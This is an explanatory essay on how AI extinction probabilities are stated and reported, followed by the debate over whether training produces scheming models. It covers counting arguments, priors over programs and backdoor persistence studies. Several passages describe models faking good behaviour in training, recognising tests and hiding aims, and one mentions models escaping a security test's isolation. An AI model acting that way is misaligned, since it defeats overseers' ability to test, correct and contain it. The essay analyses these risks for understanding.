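The simplest remedy is to print the number next to the word. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested this on 924 people with the US intelligence scale. One group saw the range in brackets after each term, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Others could click to open a table or hold the mouse over the word to see the range, and a control group saw only words. Readings matched the official meaning 66% of the time with brackets and 32% with words alone. Only the brackets made a substantial difference, which suggests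 that few readers will look for a number or a caveat that isn't in the sentence.

Stating probabilities as numbers also affects decisions. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Participants who read numerical assessments were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information than those who read verbal ones, contrary to the common worry that numbers make decision makers reckless. But when participants estimated the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were worst at estimating.

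Speakers who admit uncertainty seem to lose little trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Readers who learned that a figure was uncertain trusted it and its source slightly less. Most of that drop came from verbal statements of uncertainty rather than numerical ranges.

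These results differ in how well they apply to human extinction from AI. Readers disagreed about probability words both for drug side effects, which doctors can count, and for climate projections, which concern a future that happens only once, so they would almost certainly disagree about "a serious risk of extinction". The security experiments also concerned one-off decisions, but in a field where readers expect analysts to estimate probabilities. The findings on trust are harder to apply because a range around a p(doom) isn't based on a measurement. Those findings come from facts and figures on subjects such as migration, where a range reflects the limits of a measurement.

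None of these experiments tested where readers think an extinction probability comes from, though much of the dispute in September 2026 was about this.

### How Hubinger's number travelled

Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Maxwell (2026) reprinted both men's posts in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, an article on the news site SFist. After giving his figure, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also considered the risk from existing models low.

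The ">" in his post sets a minimum, so someone with a credence of 11% or 60% could write it. Most outlets kept the minimum. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gives both the minimum and the ten-year limit in its headline. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* and the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) also kept both. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* omits the time limit.

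Other versions changed the claim. Maxwell's headline reduced the figure to a flat 10%, and the summary beneath it added "without proper safeguards", a condition not in Hubinger's post. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) wrote for Axios that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade, a description that would also fit a probability of one in a billion.

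The word "could" caused a less obvious problem, because a 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" is literally a 10% chance that AI will become able to, whether or not it does. Hubinger's own wording is ambiguous, since he wrote that AI could kill all humans and then that "it" was above 10%. He probably meant the chance that AI will kill all humans, and most of his critics read him that way.

Press coverage distorted the time limit more than any other part of the estimate. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the next decade" in the text but "within the decade" in the summary above it, which a reader could take to mean before 2030. The Irish Times' headline twelve days after the post, *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), stated that date explicitly. The data journalist Amanda Shendruk, in *Stop trusting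 the extinction math* (2026), quoted the post correctly but a few lines later described it as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030".

Hubinger's post doesn't contain that date. It probably came from Coxon, who had written that the people building AI believe it could kill us all "by the end of the decade", without giving a probability. Someone seems to have combined this date with Hubinger's number. This is an inference from the wording, and Shendruk gives no other source for the date. In The Observation Deck's *The contagion of fear* (2026), the computer engineer Bryan Cantrill misattributes the ">10%" to Coxon and describes Hubinger as agreeing with it.

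Moving the deadline from September 2036 to the end of 2030 makes a large difference. If the yearly risk were constant, 10% over the ten years to September 2036 would mean about 4% by the end of 2030, and 10% by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% over the ten years. Hubinger thinks today's models pose little risk, so his 10% over ten years would imply even less than 4% by the end of 2030.

The line beneath The Irish Times' headline did keep the minimum. It put humanity's odds of still existing in 2030 at "almost 90 per cent", which implies a risk of slightly more than 10%.

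### What people thought the number claimed

Gold (2026), who builds AI infrastructure, accepts in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that subjective probabilities can help technical people compare and update their beliefs, but objects to publishing them. Gold argues that most people who hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science will take it for an expert estimate based on evidence. Epidemiologists had such evidence during the Covid pandemic, Gold notes, but nobody has it for extinction caused by AI.

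In *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, Dean Valentine (2026) is more sympathetic to the researchers and explains why listeners make this assumption. Most probabilities that people meet in ordinary life, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving surgery, come from a well-understood procedure. Valentine imagines a financial adviser who tells a client that a portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry even if the adviser had sincerely believed the figure, because it had influenced the client's own estimate under false pretences.

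The example is persuasive, but it exaggerates the problem in Hubinger's case. Unlike ">10%", a figure of 0.05% suggests a calculation, and Hubinger presented his figure as an opinion by writing "I personally think". A client also expects an adviser to have calculated the figure. An experiment could show how many readers expected the same of Hubinger. Researchers could show people his sentence with and without a statement that he had no model, then ask for their own estimates. If the two groups gave similar answers, Valentine would be wrong about how much the implied procedure matters.

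Gold also points out that Hubinger graduated in 2019 and that both he and Coxon have less than a decade of professional experience. In a reply reproduced in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer expressed surprise that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Coxon's own post describes three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic.

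Another twenty years in the industry would not have given Hubinger past extinctions to study, so length of experience isn't the main difficulty. Geoffrey Hinton has worked on neural networks for decades and gives a similar figure, but Scribner reported that he told CNN anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Gold is more convincing in saying that alignment is only one of the relevant subjects. An alignment researcher may know how training can produce a system with the wrong aims, but the chance that everyone dies also depends on biology, infrastructure and how governments respond.

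Cantrill thinks that experts who spread fear abuse the public's trust, and he gives an example from his student days. He and some friends ran into a university computer lab and shouted that a virus was spreading through the machines. People pulled out cables and lost coursework the week before exams. When Cantrill and his friends admitted it was a prank, some people didn't believe them. The story supports his claim that fear is hard to retract, but it is a poor comparison with Hubinger, because Cantrill knew there was no virus and Hubinger was reporting what he believed.

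Cantrill also worries that people treat the number of frightened experts as evidence in itself, when many of those experts caught the fear from one another. That is a reasonable concern about any count of p(doom)s. He then asks for extraordinary evidence to match the extraordinary claim. Bayes' rule supports this for anyone who starts with a low prior, but a more modest claim needs less evidence. Someone who starts at 0.1% needs a likelihood ratio of about 110 to reach 10%, and about 9,000 to reach 90%.

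His argument about AI itself is more useful than his argument about numbers. Engineering, he says, takes physical action as well as intelligence. Robots can't yet do what an extinction scenario would require, and he doesn't expect that to change soon enough. Machines have only as much control over physical systems as people allow. An opponent can answer that an AI system might pay people to do the physical work or deceive them into doing it. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security test got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. That incident counts against the idea that AI systems stay within the limits people set, although it involved no physical action.

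Security specialists drew a different lesson from the same incident. Artem Dinaburg of the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and that better security practice might be the more attainable place to start. He declined to predict the future, but his advice would be sensible whether the chance of extinction were 0.1% or 30%.

### False precision and distraction

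Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Like Gold, she objects that no data support it, so it rests on the speaker's reputation. She thinks averaging experts' estimates just turns many baseless numbers into one.

Shendruk is right that Hubinger's ">10%" is not a statistic, but "false precision" is an odd charge against it. He gave a round number as a minimum and no maximum, so he claimed very little precision. The charge would fit a figure such as 17% better. Shendruk also writes that expert guesses are no better than anyone else's, and quotes the AI Impacts researchers' admission that subject experts often forecast poorly. That admission doesn't establish her claim, because experts can forecast poorly and still do better than the public.

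Her other complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. The AI Incident Database has recorded more than 1,600 incidents, including a driverless car that struck a child and a scam with faked videos that cost an 86-year-old woman almost $1 million. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), showing different kinds of AI headlines to 10,800 people across three experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks, but they remained just as worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. The experiments measured people's worries after a few headlines, so they can't show whether months of coverage change what legislators or newspapers spend their time on.

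The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks what the number is for and notes that people make predictions for many reasons, including small talk, attention and reputation. One forecaster predicted that he would die three days before King Louis XI of France, which gave the king a reason to keep him alive. Forecasts can also improve decisions, but an accurate forecast does not always do so. Harford describes planners at a maker of mainframe computers who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked whether people would buy that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles, so even a perfect forecast would not have helped them.

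A minister who hears that p(doom) is 12% may still not know whether to worry about engineered pathogens, stolen models or a company that loses control of its own system. The minister does learn that the subject deserves attention, which is useful if they would otherwise ignore it.

Harford prefers forecasts that people can check. He describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of disasters of different sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. Smaller disasters happen often enough to reveal errors in the forecasts. The AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

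Those figures contradict Hubinger's. Killing everyone includes killing a billion people, so his figure implies a risk of more than 10% that a billion people will be killed by 2036. The AI forecasters put that risk below 5% even by 2050. The language models in Kauk's study gave a median of 10%, but they were answering the broader AI Impacts question, which has no deadline, so the two sets of AI forecasts may disagree less than they seem to.

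### Readers who took the risk seriously

Many people suspected that the warnings were marketing. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answers with a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without a company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. He adds that the heads of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies to promote. This is good evidence that people like Hubinger are sincere, but weaker evidence for his figure, because the survey question had no ten-year limit and included disempowerment as well as extinction.

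Some scientists raised the alarm because of what they had seen in their own work. On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, argued that mathematicians can see for themselves, perhaps better than other scientists, that the speed of AI development is very worrying. They are well placed to judge how fast AI is improving at mathematics, and nobody has to trust the companies' accounts of it. But mathematicians have no special authority on whether a system that is very good at mathematics would turn against people.

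Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and Fields medallist, takes extinction risk from AI seriously but doesn't claim to know how large it is. He joined the advisory panel of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute because he didn't know how worried he should be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that he is "far too uncertain" to persuade anyone of a particular position. He wants readers who dismiss the risk to learn the standard replies to their objections and then look for answers to those replies. His own main objection had been that an AI would need to want things before it could want to kill us. He now regards this as a first objection that people who have studied the subject have heard many times.

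Gowers does use one number. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. That is correct if he means 0.1 percentage points, since one thousandth of the world's population is about eight million. The result depends only on the size of the reduction, so it is the same whether the risk falls from 2% to 1.9% or from 30% to 29.9%. But the 0.1 is a guess, and nobody knows whether mathematicians could achieve a reduction that large.

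Gowers also describes an effect of large probabilities that the experiments on wording do not capture. For a long time he avoided thinking about the subject, partly because he feared what he might have to do about it. He wondered how he could face his young grandson without making a big effort to reduce the risk if he came to believe that there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years. Some readers may look away from a frightening number when a less frightening one might have kept their attention. Gowers was eventually moved by an invitation to help and by knowing that many intelligent people disagreed with him.

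### One claim in seven wordings

Valentine lists four alternatives to the bare number and thinks each has a serious drawback. Richard Ngo, the AI researcher who doubts that Bayesian credences suit vague claims, suggests others in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*. The table applies their advice to Hubinger's claim.

| Form | Wording | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Bare number | "I think there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by September 2036." | Any sign of how the speaker reached the number |
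| Full caveat | "There are no good models of this, and researchers disagree about the basics. If I had to give a number for AI killing everyone by September 2036, it would be above 10%." | The first sentence, if someone quotes only the second |
| Words | "There is a small but serious chance that AI will kill everyone in the next ten years." | The figure, which readers might take to be 1% or 30% |
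| Survey result | "In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment." | The speaker's own view and the deadline |
| No number | "I won't give a probability, because it would hide how little anyone knows. But the risk is much too high, and reducing it should be our top priority." | Any way to tell a speaker at 1% from one at 50% |
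| Claim about a model | "I can see several ways for AI to kill everyone in the next ten years, and no reliable way to prevent them." | How far the speaker trusts this picture |
| Number tied to a model | "My own model of AI gives a more than 10% chance of everyone dying by September 2036, before I allow for anything the model leaves out." | The speaker's overall credence |

The full caveat is the most honest of Valentine's four, but Valentine expects it to get lost when people quote it. The coverage of Hubinger mostly supports this. Reporters usually kept "he believes" or "researcher says", which fit into the same clause as the number, but his sentence about having no plan for alignment rarely made it into a headline. Hinton's "wild guess" reached Scribner's readers alongside his 10% to 20%, perhaps because it is short and vivid. A speaker could therefore put the caveat next to the figure,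 as in "my guess is above 10%".

"Small but serious" is also ambiguous, because "serious" could describe either the probability or the outcome, and extinction would be serious at any probability. The researchers who pooled the health studies kept mild and severe outcomes apart because they thought severity might change how people read the same word. Wintle and colleagues' results suggest adding the number in brackets, but then the speaker is stating a number again. The computer scientist Yann LeCun avoided both the vague wording and the number by saying that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This ranks the two risks, but a listener can't work out how likely LeCun thinks either one is.

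Quoting a survey sounds modest, but it can mislead listeners more than the speaker's own guess would. The 5% in the table is half of Hubinger's minimum, even though it covers more outcomes and has no deadline. A listener who heard him quote it would conclude that he was less worried than he is. He could instead have quoted the 2024 survey, in which over half of researchers gave at least 10%. Both statements are true, so a speaker can sound calm or alarmed by choosing between them.

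Refusing to give a number protects the speaker from the charge of inventing one. A phrase like "our top priority" still tells listeners a good deal about what the speaker wants done, so Valentine is too harsh in objecting that such a refusal conveys almost nothing. But refusing does make the speaker harder to hold to account. If the next ten years bring clear evidence that AI is safer than people feared, someone who put the risk at 40% will have to lower that figure or explain why not, while someone who called it "much too high" can repeat the phrase without explanation.

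### Separating the model from doubts about it

Ngo thinks many arguments about AI risk go wrong because people follow different rules for reporting their beliefs. Some report what their own model of the world implies. Others first adjust for the possibility that the model has flaws or gaps they can't identify. Ngo calls this possibility Knightian uncertainty, but he uses the term more loosely than Frank Knight did, since he is willing to put a rough number on it.

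Suppose a researcher's model gives a 90% chance of extinction, and she thinks there is a 40% chance that the model is missing something important. If she would fall back on 5% in that case, her overall credence is 56%. She might report either figure. If she says "90%", a listener who assumes she has already allowed for errors in the model will think she is claiming to know more about the future than anyone could. They will then argue about whether anyone can be so confident, and never discuss her reasons for expecting disaster. Ngo says this happened repeatedly in his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

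Ngo recommends making statements that stay true however much adjustment the listener assumes. For example, "I see very few plausible ways for us to survive" describes the researcher's model, and a listener can ask about those few ways without first agreeing on how far to trust the model. When a researcher does give a number, Ngo advises her to say what it leaves out.

This helps most with very high probabilities. A credence of 10% is harder to interpret because it could come from a detailed model or be what Karnofsky calls a modesty probability, which isn't based on a model. Hubinger doesn't say in his post which applies to him, and the last row of the table would be false if he had no model. He would at least have had to choose between the two if he had followed Ngo's advice.

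One commenter replied that the dispute is often about the adjustment itself. Tyler Cowen, who argues for going ahead with AI as people did with earlier technologies, thinks Yudkowsky's way of reasoning about new technology is wrong. He isn't misreading anyone's number, so more careful phrasing won't resolve the disagreement. Ngo agreed that the philosophical disagreement is real but doubted that it matters much once people discuss the details of AI.

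Other commenters pointed out that doubting a model doesn't always make the future look safer. If the researcher would fall back on 60% instead of 5%, her overall credence is 78%. Some people become more pessimistic when they find AI hard to predict, because they expect unpredictable technology to be hard to control. Saying "my model may be wrong" therefore reassures only listeners who would be fairly calm without the model.

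Another commenter suggested that speakers name the conditions under which their model would fail. A speaker might say, for example, that the model fails if running AI systems is too expensive for thousands of copies to do research in parallel. A listener who expects the cost to be that high then knows which step to dispute, and both can watch prices. Ngo answered that this leaves out the deeper doubt he had in mind, whether an idea such as AI improving itself will turn out to be a useful way to describe what happens.

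## Priors in arguments about what AI training produces

Many estimates of extinction risk from AI rest on a narrower worry, that training will produce a system whose aims differ from the ones its developers intended. The hardest version to test is scheming, in which a system behaves well in training in order to pursue other aims later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a probability of about 25% that standard training methods would produce a schemer, assuming a system that is slightly more capable than people, pursues goals and understands it is in training. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the probability that scheming arises on its own at "perhaps 0.1% or less". The odds differ by a factor of more than 300, and Carlsmith's conditions explain only part of that difference.

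They disagree mostly about a prior. But "prior" has two meanings in this debate, and only one of them is a person's credence.

### Training as updating a prior

A neural network computes its answers from parameters, which are numbers that developers set at random before training. Training then changes the parameters in many small steps, each of which makes the network do slightly better on the training examples. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent.

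A developer could do roughly what training does, but much more slowly, by drawing random parameters, testing the network on every training example, and starting again if it made a mistake. Suppose that after an enormous number of draws she has 60 networks that make no mistakes on the training examples. On new examples, 50 of them behave in one way (A) and 10 in another (B). If she picks one of the 60 at random, the probability of A is 5/6.

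This is Bayesian updating. The prior of a behaviour is how often random parameters produce it, the evidence is the training examples, and the posterior is how common the behaviour is among the networks that survive. If A and B both fit every example, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so

posterior of A ÷ posterior of B = prior of A ÷ prior of B

Carlsmith discusses research by Mingard and colleagues that treats gradient descent as an approximation to the slow method of drawing networks at random. One experiment used networks that turn several yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. Random parameters produced simple functions more often than complicated ones.

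A prior of this kind is a frequency rather than a credence. Researchers could estimate it by training a network many times from different random starts and counting how often each result occurs, as long as they could tell the results apart. They know little about this frequency for large networks, so they also have credences about its value. People in this debate often switch between the two kinds of prior without saying so.

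### Four reasons to collect coins

Carlsmith imagines developers who reward a model for collecting gold coins. One model might do well because it wants gold coins. Another might want round gold things, which in training are always coins, and a third might want the reward itself. A schemer might want as many paperclips as possible over all time, and collect coins so that its developers don't change its aims before it can gain power.

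If all four collect every coin, the training record has a likelihood ratio of 1 for any pair of them. Further tests don't help if the schemer recognises them as tests. The developers most want to know what the model would do with a real chance to escape, but they can't safely give it one, and a fake chance is informative only if the model believes it is real. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who asked his daughters how much they loved him while he was deciding how to divide his kingdom among them.

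Carlsmith thinks researchers can still study the prerequisites for scheming separately. A schemer has to understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the period for which training rewards it, and judge that doing what training rewards will bring it or other AIs power. Researchers can look for each of these in models that lack the others and so have no reason to hide anything.

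### The counting argument

The main argument for expecting schemers goes like this:

1. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific aim to do well in training, such as collecting coins or getting reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term aim, because it does well in training for the sake of that aim, whatever it is.
3. There are therefore many more possible schemers that do well in training than possible non-schemers that do.
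4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith doubts the second step's assumption that scheming is a good strategy for almost any long-term aim. He imagines stacking bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps adjusting his brain to make him a better stacker. He might end up obsessed with bricks. Training could similarly keep changing a schemer's aims while the schemer plays along, in which case playing along wouldn't protect those aims.

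Carlsmith calls the inference from step 3 to step 4 the strict counting argument, and he doesn't accept it either. Most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, but factories still build cars. Suppose there are 2^100 (about 10^30) schemer aims for every non-schemer aim. If each training step halved the schemers' advantage, a likelihood ratio of 2 against scheming, 100 steps would remove it, and the largest training runs may have more than a million steps.

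Training can select against scheming only if scheming makes a model perform at least slightly worse. Carlsmith thinks it might, because a schemer has to use some of its computation to work out that it should play along. He roughly estimates that this takes 0.1% of the model's computation. A schemer could also have a simpler aim, which would free some parameters, but he estimates no more than 0.0001% of them. The first percentage is at least a thousand times the second, though computation and parameters aren't directly comparable, and he warns that both effects could be too small to matter.

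Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up scheming, so without a good reason to think that training avoids them all, scheming deserves a substantial probability. He admits that this reasoning is "unprincipled and informal", and that in giving 25% he is "just pulling a number from my gut".

### Chords, restaurants and aims

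The strict argument relies on the principle of indifference, since it treats every possible model as equally likely. As with Alexander's 50% for unknown claims, the answer depends on how one divides the possibilities. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed in 1889 that the answer can depend on this even in a geometry problem that looks precise. He considered an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and a chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) drawn at random. He asked how probable it is that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle.

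| How to draw the chord | When it is longer than a side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pick two random points on the circle and join them. | Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point. The second point must fall on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. | 1/3 |
| Pick a random radius and a random point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. | The point must be in the half of the radius nearer the centre. | 1/2 |
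| Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has it as its midpoint. | The point must be inside a smaller circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. | 1/4 |

Each method treats a different set of possibilities as equally likely, and the phrase "at random" doesn't specify which set to use. But if someone chooses the two end points by spinning a pointer twice, the answer is 1/3, and anyone can check this by drawing a few hundred chords that way and counting.

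Carlsmith has a similar example about Bob, who is going out to eat. In one version, his town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. The probability that he eats Chinese food is 91% if every restaurant is equally likely, but 33% if every cuisine is. The result for the coin collectors also depends on what is treated as equally likely. Treating every aim as equally likely makes a schemer almost certain, while treating the four kinds of model as equally likely gives 25%. That matches Carlsmith's figure, although he reached it a different way.

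Training is a specific process, like spinning the pointer, rather than an unspecified choice "at random". It produces schemers with some frequency, even if nobody knows what that frequency is. Counting the possible aims gives that frequency only if training is roughly equally likely to produce each one.

### The same reasoning about overfitting

Belrose and Pope test the counting argument on a question with a known answer. A network overfits if it learns its training examples but not the pattern behind them, so it fails on new examples. A network that has learned the pattern must give particular answers to new examples, while one that overfits can give almost any answers. There are therefore many more ways to overfit than to learn the pattern, so by the strict argument, training should nearly always produce overfitting.

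Their example is a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs and 19,999 possible sums. The researchers trained it on 992 problems, which leaves 99,999,008 pairs whose answers the training examples don't determine. The number of ways to fill in those answers has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of those ways get most new sums wrong. But networks trained on these problems learned to solve new ones.

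Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training examples but fail on new ones, so they don't generalise merely because such functions are beyond them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for doing well on the training examples and badly on others. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. The same kind of network reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples after ordinary training.

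This objection to the strict argument is convincing, but it gives much weaker support for a probability of 0.1%. If the counting argument is no evidence, its likelihood ratio is 1, and people who reject it should return to the credence they would have had without it, which may not be low.

Belrose and Pope give some positive reasons for a low probability of scheming. Deep networks behave much like collections of shallower ones, which may be bad at the long chains of reasoning that scheming needs. Networks also tend to learn functions in which a small change in input produces a small change in output, whereas a schemer has to switch from good behaviour to bad on a subtle cue. These are the right kind of reason, because they concern what training favours. But Belrose and Pope give each only a couple of sentences, and a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can follow a long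 chain even if it is shallow.

### Counting programs

Evan Hubinger, whose ">10%" caused the dispute of September 2026, had argued for years that scheming is likely. In a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, he objected that it counted functions (complete lists of inputs and outputs) when it should have counted the algorithms that compute them.

He gives the example of data points that lie on a straight line. A huge number of programs draw that line, because a programmer can take the shortest one and add any amount of text that does nothing. A learner can therefore fit the line in many ways, just as it can memorise the points in many ways.

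Suppose that every program is 100 bits long and all are equally likely. If drawing the line takes 20 bits, the other 80 can be anything, so 2^80 programs draw it. If memorising the points takes 70 bits, the other 30 decide what happens everywhere else, so 2^30 programs memorise. Those memorising programs may compute a billion different functions, while the others all compute one, but a random program is still 2^50 times as likely to draw the line. Counted this way, the possibilities correctly favour learning the pattern. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* applies the idea to neural networks, with settings of the parameters in the role of programs. (Solomonoff induction is an idealised way of predicting data that considers every possible program and favours short ones.)

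In another comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes explains how this could favour schemers. A program that specifies "The goal is helpfulness" is longer than one that specifies only "The goal is" and lets the random bits that follow determine the goal. A schemer can have almost any goal, so its program can leave the goal to those random bits.

Whether schemers are more likely than helpful models depends on how many bits are needed for everything besides the aim. Suppose a helpful model takes 45 bits, including 15 to specify its aim, and a schemer takes 40. Then there are 2^60 schemers and 2^55 helpful models, so schemers are 32 times as likely. If a schemer needs ten more bits for its extra reasoning, helpful models are 32 times as likely instead. Nobody has measured these lengths for a real network, so counting programs makes the argument coherent but doesn't show which kind of model is more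 likely.

Byrnes answers that anyone discussing a very capable AI has already assumed that it can plan and deceive, so schemers incur no extra penalty for having those abilities. This is a good answer as far as having the abilities goes, but a schemer also has to keep using them, which is the 0.1% penalty in Carlsmith's calculation. Byrnes accepts that deception takes more computation but thinks this may be negligible as evidence against scheming.

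Belrose replied to Hubinger that training adjusts the parameters of a network of fixed size and structure, rather than searching over programs of different lengths. Hubinger said that he could adapt the mathematics to fixed sizes and would be happy to count parameter settings directly, but that nobody understands them well enough yet. He also acknowledged having no airtight proof that deception is likely in neural networks. In an earlier talk he had counted more loosely, saying that there is "essentially only one" model that has exactly our values built into it and a huge number that behave well for other reasons. The argument Hubinger had in mind was easy to misread, and Belrose and Pope may have misread it.

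### How to reason without knowing

Belrose and Pope think the hazy argument fails for the same reason as the strict one, since there also seem to be lots of ways to overfit. Carlsmith's reply returns to Bob. Suppose that last week he could choose between 1,000 cinemas and 100 golf courses, and he went golfing. Counting the options would have favored the wrong activity, but it would be odd to conclude that the number of Chinese restaurants is no evidence of where he ate. Carlsmith thinks it was reasonable to give overfitting a substantial probability before anyone had the evidence, as many experts did.

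He also asks what Belrose and Pope would replace the principle of indifference with. If one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer, most of us would give a named resident we know nothing else about a probability of about 1 in 1,000 of being the murderer. Someone who rejects the principle altogether has to explain why that seems right. But the example supports the principle more for suspects than for aims, because aims, unlike people, have no natural unit. "Make paperclips" could count as one aim or as a million, depending on whether one separates aims by the size and colour of the paperclips.

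The success of ordinary training would count against scheming if the networks that generalise had some property that schemers lack. Carlsmith makes his best point when he asks which property that is. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but schemers may have simpler aims. Consistency between training and later use doesn't rule schemers out either, because a schemer pursues the same aim throughout.

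In a May 2026 exchange on LessWrong, a defender of counting arguments suggested, using numbers made up for illustration, that a random superintelligent network might have a 1 in 10^9999 chance of being friendly, and a trained one about 50%. The defender later added that friendly aims are rare on almost any way of dividing the possibilities, unless one builds friendliness into the division. A critic of counting arguments replied by analogy that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would build a creature at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution repeatedly produced such creatures with legs.

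The critic and the defender agreed on a good deal. The critic accepted that counting provides some evidence, though weaker evidence the less it reflects how developers train systems. The defender thought almost all the work is in finding out how training changes the odds. If training can move a probability from 1 in 10^9999 to 50%, the starting figure hardly matters compared with the size of the change.

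### Disputes that don't depend on the word

Some of this disagreement is only about the word "indifference". One prior over programs sets each bit by a fair coin flip, which gives a particular 20-bit program a probability of about one in a million and a particular 40-bit program about one in a trillion. Hubinger calls this prior indifferent because 0 and 1 are equally likely. Belrose agrees with the probabilities but objects that the prior isn't indifferent, because it gives short programs far more probability than long ones.

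People would still disagree about how to reason from ignorance even if they used different terms. A company that has no idea whether its model is scheming still has to decide how much to spend on guarding against scheming, and Carlsmith and Belrose would probably give it different advice. No experiment on AI could settle how much weight the number of possibilities deserves on its own, although good experiments would make that number matter less.

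Other disagreements are about AI itself, and people can state them without mentioning a prior. One is whether a trained model has an aim that is separate from the rest of it. Belrose and Pope think that a model learns many habits, which people may or may not sum up as an aim. If they are right, training has no list of aims to choose from. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many plans and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They expect that a planner with enough plans to choose from would have staff clean the operating theatre forever and never operate, rather than plot against the hospital. Carlsmith replies that people have aims that explain their actions, as when someone buys a flight because they want to go to New York, and that a very capable AI might too.

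An experiment by Langosco and colleagues, first published in 2021, bears on how easily training produces the wrong aim. They trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem. This easy fix is encouraging about ordinary mistakes, but Byrnes points out that the agent was too simple to have schemed.

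Another factual question is whether training removes deception once it exists. In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues reported training language models to behave badly on a particular cue, then giving them ordinary safety training. The larger models kept the hidden behaviour, while small ones tended to lose it. Hubinger first wrote that this disproved the idea that training naturally removes deceptive reasoning, then accepted that "disprove" was too strong. The result is evidence that deception can survive training, but it is much weaker evidence about whether deception would arise in the first place, because the researchers trained the models to have it.

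More recent misbehaviour doesn't necessarily point to scheming. OpenAI's models broke out of a security test in July 2026, which a schemer might have done, but so might a model that only wanted a high score. Carlsmith suggests that developers could tell the two apart by truthfully offering a reward for bad behaviour. A model that wants reward should then show the behaviour, while a schemer has a reason to hide it.

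## Restating the risk as representability, optimality and resource limits

Someone who can't settle on a prior for scheming can still ask what it would take for training to produce a schemer. The model must be able to behave that way at all, the behaviour must do well enough by the standard that training applies, and training must be able to find it with the computation and data available. That gives three questions about any dangerous behaviour:

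- Representability: can this class of models express the behaviour?
- Optimality: does it score as well as the intended behaviour under the training criterion?
- Resource limits: can training find it, and can the model run it, within the available computation, memory and data?

The questions come from learning theory, arguments about what training favours, and the theory of computation, rather than from a single published proposal.

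### What a class of models can express

Suppose an alarm multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed weight, adds the results and sounds if the total is above a threshold. No choice of weights makes it sound when exactly one of two switches is on and stay silent otherwise. With both switches off, the total is zero and the alarm must stay silent, so the threshold can't be negative. Each weight must exceed the threshold for the alarm to sound when only that switch is on. The two weights together then exceed it as well, so the alarm also sounds when both switches are on. This proof rules out an alarm of this kind that sounds only for exactly one switch, whatever prior probability someone gave that risk.

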